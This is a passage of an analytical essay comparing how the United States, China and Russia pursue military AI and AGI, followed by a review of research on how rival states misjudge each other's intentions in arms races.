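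Since 1979, China has used force far less than the United States or Russia. It has not sent an army across the world to replace a government, as the United States did in Iraq, or tried to conquer a large neighbour, as Russia has in Ukraine. Mearsheimer predicts that as China grows it will "effectively emulate the United States", and for most of this period it lacked the military reach to do so. That reach has since grown. Heath, Curriden and colleagues (2021), in *China's Military Interventions*, found that since the mid-2000s China has sent forces as far as Africa more often, but in small numbers and for missions other than war, such as patrols against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. This is modest evidence that China does not fight abroad simply because it can get there, though a few patrol ships give it far less power to fight than a fleet of aircraft carriers would.

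Heath and colleagues also report that Beijing continues to prepare for a major operation to settle the status of Taiwan. China is probably less ready than the United States to use force in most of the world, but it may well be as ready to do so over Taiwan. Culture explains little of this pattern. Territory, the fear of losing ground and the beliefs of particular leaders explain more, and those fears and beliefs can change faster than states could negotiate any agreement on AI.

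## What the United States, China and Russia are doing with military and advanced AI

What the three governments now order, buy and use is more direct evidence about AI than the record of past wars, but it is not equally visible. The United States publishes much of its policy. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish little beyond doctrine and purchasing notices, and outsiders learn about Russian systems partly from Ukrainians who take apart crashed drones. Comparing American military orders with Chinese diplomatic speeches would make the United States look much more militarised, partly because its orders are public.

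### America's military wants to move faster

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "speed wins". He ordered seven projects, including one to test new ways of fighting with AI, one to develop AI agents that help with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and one to give commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

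He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which could mean that an AI system does what its users intend, or only that officials agree with one another. If he meant the first, he was judging that getting ahead is worth more than the danger of hurrying, which is the judgement that produces a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model.

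President Trump then ordered military and intelligence agencies in June to adopt the most advanced models faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he justified this partly by asserting that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum gives no evidence for this claim, as is usual for presidential orders.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying troops under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of the increase would go to a small office that tests drones with special-operations troops. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Congress may approve less than the Pentagon requested.

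On 30 September Hegseth announced plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), on the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in the Pacific or in space. According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the department aims to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. A new command needs legislation, but the two officials who signed the memo wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

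The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheaper equipment. People could steer many of these systems by remote control, so we can't tell from the word "autonomous" in the command's name how often machines will choose targets.

American forces already use commercial AI in operations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in its campaign against Iran. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, planners of the Iran operations reportedly relied on a 20-month-old version of Claude, because certifying a newer one for highly sensitive work can take over a year. If so, the military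 is far from meeting Hegseth's 30-day goal.

### What American rules require of people

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it exempts autonomous cyber weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some defence leaders think the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, which is the usual argument against restraint.

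Some American weapons can already operate without a human decision. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that these weapons count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps a person involved. The Pentagon could therefore field autonomous weapons by changing that policy, without visibly changing the hardware.

That policy is under revision. Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. In July a Senate panel approved a bill to define human judgment more precisely. The bill would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, said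 that lethal decisions need "a conscience, not just an algorithm", as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. In five seconds a person could cancel an obvious mistake but could hardly check whether a vehicle is carrying soldiers or civilians.

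American targeting doctrine may be loosening too. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of Western press reports, describes a revised doctrine under which humans still initiate action. It reportedly also describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, has an interest in making America look reckless, but the reported change is consistent with Hegseth's strategy.

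American companies have resisted some of this. Anthropic refused a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of its models because it wanted to keep its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and a federal court then issued an injunction against the label, as Fudan University recounts. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April, in a contract with language against using its models in autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to ensure that no company can switch off a model the military depends on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that this would apply even if the company had safety concerns.

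The United States takes a militarised approach to AI by its own account, though parts of Congress and industry publicly object. Outsiders would find it much harder to see disagreement inside China's or Russia's armed forces.

### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gives armed forces engines and heavy weapons. Informatisation connects them through networks and sensors, so that a warship can fire at a ship that only a distant aircraft has seen. In the third stage, "intelligentised" warfare, AI sorts the data from those sensors and helps commanders decide faster and strike more precisely. In a fleet, for example, software would compare thousands of radar and satellite images, pick out the most important enemy ship and suggest which vessel should fire.

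The PLA connects this to the theory of system destruction warfare, in which it would paralyse an enemy by hitting its headquarters, sensors and communications. AI would help it find the weak points. American planners also want to see and decide faster than the enemy, so the two doctrines have much in common.

The most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These notices describe what a buyer wants and invite bids. The researchers found them using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking against the original Chinese.

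The PLA requested AI for every domain of war. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to choose targets, generate deepfakes, recognise people by their walk, and predict unrest from news and social media. Probasco and her colleagues explain that the PLA especially values software that advises commanders, because it sees its own officers as a weakness.

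Many of the PLA's requests were aimed at American strengths. It repeatedly asked for ways to detect US Navy ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. China could want these to keep the US Navy out of a war over Taiwan. But a system that finds submarines near Taiwan might also help find the ones that carry America's nuclear missiles. American planners can't ignore that possibility, whatever Beijing intends, so Washington would face a security dilemma.

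A purchasing request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a system, but not that a contractor delivered it or that it works. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and her colleagues saw no classified notices, and they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. They also did not count the requests in each category, so we can't tell from their work whether the PLA cares more about targeting than about communications, for example.

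Contract awards are slightly better evidence of actual capability. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. Only 338 won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA made up 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards. An older CSET study of 273 suppliers found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010. Both findings could be right, since the PLA may buy from many small private firms while large state-owned organisations win the most contracts.

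More recent purchases include products that civilians use. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 update from CSET, reports that the PLA is adopting commercial Chinese language models and has requested DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs in its notices. A Chinese company can therefore end up helping the PLA by building a better chatbot or camera drone, much as American companies help the Pentagon.

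### Chinese doubts about military AI

People who write for the PLA are less confident about AI than its slogans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET report by Sam Bresnick, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. The writers worried that poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing would hold the PLA back, and some questioned whether commanders could trust AI systems in combat.

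These doubts are evidence that the PLA is not rushing ahead without thinking. But most of them concern whether AI would work, and an officer who thinks the PLA lacks good data may conclude that it should buy more sensors. Experts also have a reason to stress problems that their own institutes could be paid to solve. The doubts would be stronger evidence of restraint if the PLA had delayed or cancelled systems because of them, but there is little sign of that in the purchasing notices.

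The weakness of PLA officers might lead party leaders to distrust their judgement and let machines make more decisions. But the leaders might also fear a machine that acts without orders, since the PLA exists to protect the party and the party insists on commanding it. The PLA has no public counterpart to the American directive, so outsiders can't tell how much human control it requires. At the United Nations, China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons.

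Outsiders also do not know how much of this equipment is in service. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that in September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade proved that the vehicles exist, but not that they can choose targets. China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for AI, so its AI spending cannot be fairly compared with the Pentagon's $54 billion request. China has also not fought a war in which outsiders could have observed how the systems perform.

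### Russia's drones in Ukraine

Russia, by contrast, is using its AI systems before it has finished developing them. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", but added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. The defence ministry created an AI department in 2022. Russia's published military concept makes a human responsible for the use of AI weapons, but the government insists that each state should decide for itself what human control means.

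In Ukraine, electronic jamming has done more than doctrine to make drones autonomous. A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last seconds of an attack. If the drone carries a small computer that can recognise a vehicle, the pilot can choose the target from a distance and let the drone finish the attack alone. A drone that can do this is a fairly short technical step from one that looks for vehicles by itself.

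Russia seems to have let a drone select its own targets, at least experimentally. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets without a pilot. It contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an American Nvidia module. Ukraine has a reason to publicise foreign parts in Russian weapons, because it wants its allies to enforce their sanctions, but it also showed photographs of the parts. Examining the wreckage can't establish how often the V2U chose its own targets in battle, or how often it chose wrongly.

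Ukraine has developed similar guidance for its own drones, and it formed a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, a year before Russia did. Russia invaded and Ukraine is defending itself, yet both responded to jamming in much the same way. This is good evidence for the structural position, at least for weapons that help in the current fighting. But both sides also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying many drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot interrupt and which keeps a person in control. An army under pressure will use a cheap alternative when it works, and it may want drones that reach their targets more than it wants autonomous weapons.

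Russia has also gone further than the others in combining unmanned vehicles with nuclear weapons. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russia keeps secret how autonomously Poseidon would operate after launch.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

We can't tell from China's drones and targeting software whether Beijing also wants to be first to AGI. A 2024 report warned Congress that China was in a race to AGI. Garrison Lovely found no evidence for this in the report, but the warning could still have turned out to be right. To check, we have to look separately at the party leadership, the companies and the army, because they say and do different things.

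China's top leaders first used a term for AGI in April 2023, when the Politburo called for its development. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", as the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in early 2025 in a piece staged as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. A few months after the Politburo's call, the People's Daily used the term for systems that can do several tasks rather than one. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects that planned data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry put AGI on the same list as humanoid robots and the metaverse.

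Later plans mostly concern the economy. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and education, and the current five-year plan singles out robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that today's methods would lead to AGI soon. Regulators also made companies wait months for permission to release chatbots, which would be unlikely if the government thought a few months' lead would decide which country dominated the world.

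Some official language suggests otherwise. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI and has since rejected American calls for a slowdown, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI". He called AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition between great powers. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, though the details mostly concern uses such as government services and self-driving cars. Talk of strong AI or superintelligence in a party newspaper means somebody important takes the idea seriously, but it could express ambition, worry or a request for funding.

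### Companies that want AGI

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called it "our destination", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has talked about superintelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu was more sceptical and said that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence. Chinese founders may be talking about AGI to attract investors and researchers, as American founders do, but some have also built models close to the best American ones.

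They have had much less money to do it with.

| Investor | Planned or actual spending | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About $17.5 billion a year, for three years from 2025 | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Bank of China | About $28 billion a year, for five years from 2025 | Loans and investment across the whole AI industry, including robotics |
| Google | $52.6 billion in 2024 | The company's total capital spending |
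| Microsoft | $75.6 billion in 2024 | The company's total capital spending |
| Amazon | $77.8 billion in 2024 | The company's total capital spending, including warehouses |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | $650 billion announced for 2026 | Mostly AI |

The Chinese figures and the 2024 figures come from ChinaTalk, and the last figure is from Brookings. They don't measure quite the same things, but accounting differences could not explain a gap this large.

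There is the least public evidence about the third group, the army. The PLA requests that CSET describes were for language models that companies could supply within months, to analyse news, fuse data and advise commanders. None of this looks like a project to build AGI, but the PLA would be unlikely to invite public bids for such a project, so the notices can't rule one out. Public documents can't rule out a Pentagon project either. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's June memorandum mentions AGI or superintelligence, but each either has a classified annex or orders one.

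ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the stronger argument, especially about the government. It said it would change its mind if the state or big investors concentrated their resources and also changed their tone in public. In spring 2026, Brookings and Graylin still saw Chinese companies competing mainly on efficiency, low prices and putting AI into products. Their accounts support ChinaTalk's conclusion, but all of these writers think Washington exaggerates the race, and none had access to the party's internal deliberations.

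The division between companies and leaders may not last. Graylin, who worked for American technology companies in China for 35 years, describes Chinese labs as commercial rivals that have little to do with any national plan, but says the state can direct them when it believes critical interests are at stake. If party leaders came to share Liang's view of AGI, they could build on the work these labs have already done.

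### Preference or means

China's modest spending on AGI could reflect its leaders' priorities or their limited access to chips. One way to tell is to see what China does when it can buy more chips. Washington has now allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. According to Brookings, Beijing responded by restricting imports to protect its own chip industry. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicating that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by about spring 2026.

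Beijing's choice is the best evidence that preference explains part of the difference. A government racing to build AGI soon would want every good chip immediately. One that expected the contest to last decades, and had seen Washington cut off supplies before, might sensibly accept slower progress now to build its own chips. The choice is therefore strong evidence that Beijing doesn't think AGI is a year or two away, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI eventually.

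ChinaTalk's sceptic had earlier made a similar argument about China's use of chips. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small and underused data centres. That looks like a lack of interest in enormous models, but it could also be waste, since local governments built many of the data centres and chips of different makes are hard to combine for training. Anthropic has reported that Chinese companies still complain that they can't get enough computing power, so they probably want to do more than their computing power allows, even if the party does not.

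The three countries differ less on autonomous weapons. All of them want large numbers of cheap drones, use or seek AI to find targets, and buy from commercial companies. They also define human control loosely enough to allow more autonomy later. The United States has more money and has tested its targeting software in war. Russia has had less choice of components but far more combat in which to try them. China's factories make most of the world's small drones, and it has a possible war over Taiwan to prepare for. These differences are mostly in means and circumstances, and the conduct of China and Russia gives little reason to hope that either would forgo such weapons out of distaste for them.

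Russia's absence from the race to AGI is almost no evidence of what it wants, because it has none of the world's leading AI laboratories and sanctions since 2022 have made advanced chips expensive and hard to obtain.

CSET's material does not show that China wants to use AI in nuclear command or has the means to do so. The closest evidence is the PLA's interest in software that would interpret world events for senior decision-makers. Probasco and her colleagues warn that this could make a crisis harder to control, because a government sending a signal would have to consider how a machine might interpret it.

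Foreign governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing a secret Chinese AI project on the scale of the largest American ones, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city. They would be much less likely to notice that an army had changed the software in its drones so that a person no longer had to approve the target.

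## How accurately rivals read each other's intentions

Governments can photograph a rival's missile silos or data centres by satellite, but they have to guess why the rival built them. Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure how well people judge such intentions. Most have questioned students and ordinary citizens, though a few have questioned legislators and officials. Their research covers warships and nuclear weapons rather than AI, so we can use it to understand how rivals tend to misjudge each other, but not to establish what Washington and Beijing now believe about each other's AI plans.

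### The mirror image

Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and talked to people there. In 1961 he reported that their distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them", as Abbe (2026) recounts in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. People on each side thought the other side's government was the aggressor, deceived its own citizens and could not be trusted. Bronfenbrenner called this a mirror image and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

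These were one traveller's impressions, and Soviet citizens may have been careful about what they told an American. Also, when two rivals see each other the same way, at least one of them may be right. Russia and Ukraine each call the other the aggressor, but Russia invaded Ukraine. To show that a country misjudges its rival, researchers have to compare what it thinks the rival wants with what the rival actually wants.

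*Perceived Images* (Frei 1986), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compared the two governments' official documents and drew on interviews with officials in both capitals. In Moscow, Frei met generals and staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The institute's director wrote in the foreword that the results might seem "quite sobering", because the two governments' views looked irreconcilable. Frei cautioned that official statements are not the same as behaviour, and that there was more room for practical cooperation than the statements suggested.

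### The perceptual dilemma

Scott Plous tried to find out what each side wanted as well as what it believed. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) defines a perceptual dilemma as a situation in which both sides like mutual arms reductions best and most want to avoid disarming while the other arms, but each thinks the other would most like to arm alone.

| | Own first choice | Own last choice | What it thinks the rival would like best |
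|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Arming alone | Disarming alone | Arming alone |
| **Perceptual dilemma** | Both reducing | Disarming alone | Arming alone |

In the payoffs used earlier, this is the case where each state values racing alone at 3 but believes its rival values it at 5. Both therefore race, and because each sees the other do what it expected, neither has reason to think it was mistaken.

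To test this, Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that a perceptual dilemma might describe the nuclear arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma.

Relying on stand-ins weakens this result considerably. A full test has to establish what each side's leaders wanted and what they thought the other side's leaders wanted. The senators could answer only for America. If Soviet leaders would privately have liked to arm alone, senators who suspected this were right, whatever the stand-ins said. The declarations don't help much, because a government seeking an advantage would also have said it favoured disarmament.

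The senators' answers about their own side are open to a similar doubt. Few politicians would tell a researcher that they hoped the Soviet Union would disarm while America kept its weapons. So although the survey is reasonable evidence of how senators saw the arms race, it does little to show that they were wrong about Moscow.

For his 1993 article, Plous also surveyed members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments, asking them to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred. He presented their answers as further support for the perceptual dilemma. These legislators had less need to defend either superpower's record, but they were still guessing, and both their countries were friendly with the United States. But when other researchers questioned Australian parliamentarians, soldiers, business people and peace groups, more respondents described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual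 dilemma.

Plous also accepted that the two governments' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but he claimed that a perceptual dilemma had become the better description by the time he wrote. If he was right, a state's preferences can change while its rival's beliefs about them stay the same.

### Opening with restraint

If two states are trapped by a mistaken belief, one of them might escape by acting in a way the belief does not predict. Plous (1987) tested this in a laboratory in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. He put some players in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Some faced an opponent that matched their moves throughout, while others faced one that cooperated at first, whatever they did, and then started to match them.

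Players stayed competitive in both games, in how they felt and how they played, when the opponent only matched their moves. Opening with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because a player who arms out of suspicion takes a matching opponent's arming as confirmation, while continued cooperation gives the player a reason to doubt the suspicion. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player has no mistaken suspicion to correct, and can exploit the opponent's cooperation to collect the payoff of 5.

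Plous therefore recommended a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which caps the loss if the rival doesn't respond. Suppose two states are racing and expect to play 20 rounds with the payoffs above. If one state holds back for three rounds and the rival then joins in, the first state ends up with 68 points, instead of the 40 it would have got if both had kept racing. If the rival never responds, the first state goes back to racing after those three rounds and ends up with 34. The attempt is worth making if there is more than about an 18% chance that the rival will respond.

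This works less well if a state could lose for good within three rounds. If an unresponsive rival could use them to build a superintelligence and leave the first state with nothing permanently, the chance of a response would have to be above 59%. A pause of a few months carries little of this risk in a drone programme, but might carry more in frontier AI, depending on how close a government thinks its rival is.

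Because Plous chose which game his players played, his experiment shows what might work in a perceptual dilemma, but not whether the superpowers were in one.

### How Chinese and American citizens judge each other

The best recent evidence comes from *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, a paired survey experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024). They questioned members of the public in both countries, so they didn't need stand-ins. According to Abbe, they collected the data in 2016 and used two scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Respondents judged the motives behind each side's actions and said how their own country should respond. Some had to consider the other side's perspective before answering.

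People in both China and the United States saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as offensive. This thinking drives security dilemmas, and it was stronger in China. Chinese respondents saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones.

Asking people to take the other side's perspective made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it increased Chinese respondents' preference for escalating after the United States had backed off. The Chinese respondents tended to read American actions as signs of resolve rather than trust, and saw de-escalation as weakness. If Chinese leaders think the same way, an American pause in AI could lead China to apply pressure rather than pause too, at least if Washington did nothing more than announce it.

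The comparison calls for caution. Chinese respondents may have hesitated to tell a pollster that their own government was acting aggressively, which would widen the gap between how they judged the two sides. American opinion has also changed a lot since 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Only 14% had a favourable view of China in 2023, though this had recovered to 27% by 2026. She suspects that Americans may now react more as the Chinese respondents did. This is plausible, but data from 2016 cannot show whether it is true.

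*War or Peace* (2017) found a similar pattern using money games, in which 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each decided whether to strike a partner first. Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and Americans more often than they struck people from their own country. In a follow-up, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews about economic ties between the United States and China. Those who saw a positive account made fewer first strikes against Chinese partners, while those who saw a negative one became angrier and made more. Most of the strikes were defensive, made mainly out of fear of being struck.

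### Why trying to understand a rival can fail

Empathy, which people often recommend as the cure for a security dilemma, may fail because those who try to see through a rival's eyes do it badly. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 people in the United States, on issues where she could check the answers. Half said why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and what emotions they felt about it. The other half guessed what people worried about the issue would say.

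People who shared the worry guessed better than chance, while those who did not were right less often than chance. The second group's wrong answers were still closer to the truth than random ones, so they were evidently trying to understand the worried people but had the wrong idea of them. Thinking about those people's emotions first did not help.

These were Americans guessing about other people's worries on familiar topics, with no enemy trying to deceive them. An American official who is sure missile defences threaten nobody would have a harder task working out why they alarm Beijing. An official who thinks loss of control over AI is science fiction might also fail to see that a Chinese proposal for limits came from real fear.

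People's existing beliefs affect both how accurate their empathy is and what effect it has. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, found that perspective taking made Americans more cooperative towards other countries only if they had particular partisan leanings. Abbe describes an experiment in China's Zhejiang province in which students divided money with a partner. Considering the partner's viewpoint led them to send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a simulated arms race in Canada, however, outcomes were more peaceful when both negotiators considered each other's perspective. They negotiated face to face, so each could ask what the other wanted instead of just imagining it.

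### Whether strength makes a state less afraid

The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that stronger states feel less safe and judge their rivals less calmly. In his account, people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs, and pay less attention to information about others.

In a 2021 survey experiment, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was about to get a nuclear bomb. All of them read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually attack with it. Those leading a country much more powerful than the neighbour rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those leading a country of similar power.

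Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 Americans in 2024. Participants leading a powerful country were slightly more likely than those leading a weak one to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions. They were also much more willing to attack its nuclear sites, by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. But Pomeroy had told them an attack had a 90% chance of success, compared with 5% for the weak country, which may explain their greater support for it. The small difference in how they judged the neighbour's intentions is harder to explain that way.

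Pomeroy found a similar pattern among real elites. In a 2020 survey of 245 influential Russians, including officials, officers and legislators, those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This is only a correlation, and loyal supporters of Vladimir Putin might believe both because the government tells them to. In declassified American documents from the Cold War, a sense of American power was also associated with fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. In a separate set of five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, Pomeroy found that people who felt their country was stronger were more hawkish, meaning they put more faith in force and threats.

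If these results carry over to AI, they count against the plan to build a large American lead before negotiating. The lead might make Washington more suspicious of Beijing, and so less willing to accept an agreement. China's growing power could have the same effect on Beijing. The measured effects on threat perception are too small to rule out such a plan, but they don't support the hope that a government will feel less threatened when it is ahead.

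### Different mistakes on each side

Abbe thinks Americans and Chinese make different mistakes about each other. Drawing on decades of research in psychology, she argues that Americans tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. An American who sees China build missiles is likely to conclude that China is aggressive, rather than ask what it might be reacting to. She thinks this habit contributed to the decision in 2003 to purge senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from Iraqi public life. Officials assumed the members were true believers, though many people join a ruling party to advance their careers.

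She also finds that Americans more often forget that others can't see what they see. In one experiment, a partner told participants which objects to move around a grid, but could see only some of the objects. Of the American students, 65% moved the wrong object or asked which one the partner meant, while only one Chinese student did so, once.

Kertzer and his co-authors found that Chinese respondents were more inclined to see hostility in the other side's actions, even though the evidence above suggests that Chinese observers should be the better judges of American intentions. Abbe's explanation is that East Asian participants are good at taking the perspective of friends and members of their own group, but that this skill may not extend to outsiders, least of all rivals. She therefore attributes American errors more to self-centred assumptions and Chinese errors more to a fixed view of the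 United States as an adversary.

The argument is speculative as an account of how governments behave. Many of the experiments used students, and some of the East Asian ones took place in Japan, Korea or Singapore rather than China. The findings also conflict. A similar grid experiment found the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks found very few differences. Chinese hostility towards the United States may also come more from recent history and state media than from habits of thought. For instance, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and many Chinese people never accepted the American explanation that it was an accident.

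### Whether people project onto rivals

In the surveys, people say that their own country wants security but attribute worse motives to the rival. The results mostly point to this error rather than to projection, although critics of American policy often accuse officials of projecting American ambitions onto China. If people were projecting what they say about their own country, they would assume that the rival wanted security too.

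In a study that Abbe summarises, Daniel Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The Americans preferred that both sides scale back, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer China to escalate alone. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preference, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. Here projection made people less suspicious, and a bit more of it might have eased a perceptual dilemma.

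Kertzer and four co-authors compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they stereotyped it rather than projecting their own views onto it. If American experts rely on stereotypes about their fellow citizens, they may well do the same with Chinese leaders.

This evidence doesn't rule out projection by Americans, because surveys record only the motives people admit to. An official who privately wants America to dominate through AI, and assumes Xi Jinping wants the same for China, would still tell a pollster that America acts in self-defence. But the evidence does count against projection being the main reason the two publics fear each other. It also means that telling people to stop assuming their rivals are like them could backfire, since many already believe their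 rivals are nothing like them.

### From publics to leaders

Ordinary people do not decide whether to race, so these results matter only if leaders think in similar ways. In 2022, Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tested on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their political attitudes arose because elites are a different mix of people, rather than because they have special expertise.

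Advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and revised their estimates less when given new information. Committees may therefore be slow to notice when a rival is offering reassurance.

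Officials may also have reasons to sound more hawkish than they are. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, an opinion piece in Duck of Minerva, argues that the security bureaucracies of both countries encourage mistrust and pessimistic assumptions. The political scientists Michael Cerny and Rory Truex have looked at career pressure among American foreign policy professionals, who may worry that a soft line on China will lose them a job. Where such pressure exists, both Beijing and the American president will hear more hostility towards China than American experts feel. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, question the common belief that Americans agree about China.

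There is much less evidence about Chinese leaders. Nobody has run these experiments on the Politburo, and Chinese experts who disagree with the official view of America have stronger reasons to keep quiet than their American counterparts do. If those experts stay silent, a leader could misjudge America more than the public does. He could also judge it more accurately if he has good intelligence and private channels to Washington.

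Chinese leaders seem to have badly misread the United States at least once. In 2020, according to Mark Milley, then America's most senior general, people in the Chinese government feared an imminent American attack. Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming. Beijing could test that assurance by waiting a few weeks. It would take much longer to find out whether a rival secretly meant to be first to superintelligence, and a government that wrongly suspected this might start racing long before it discovered its mistake.

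## Weapons programmes that rivals imagined or missed

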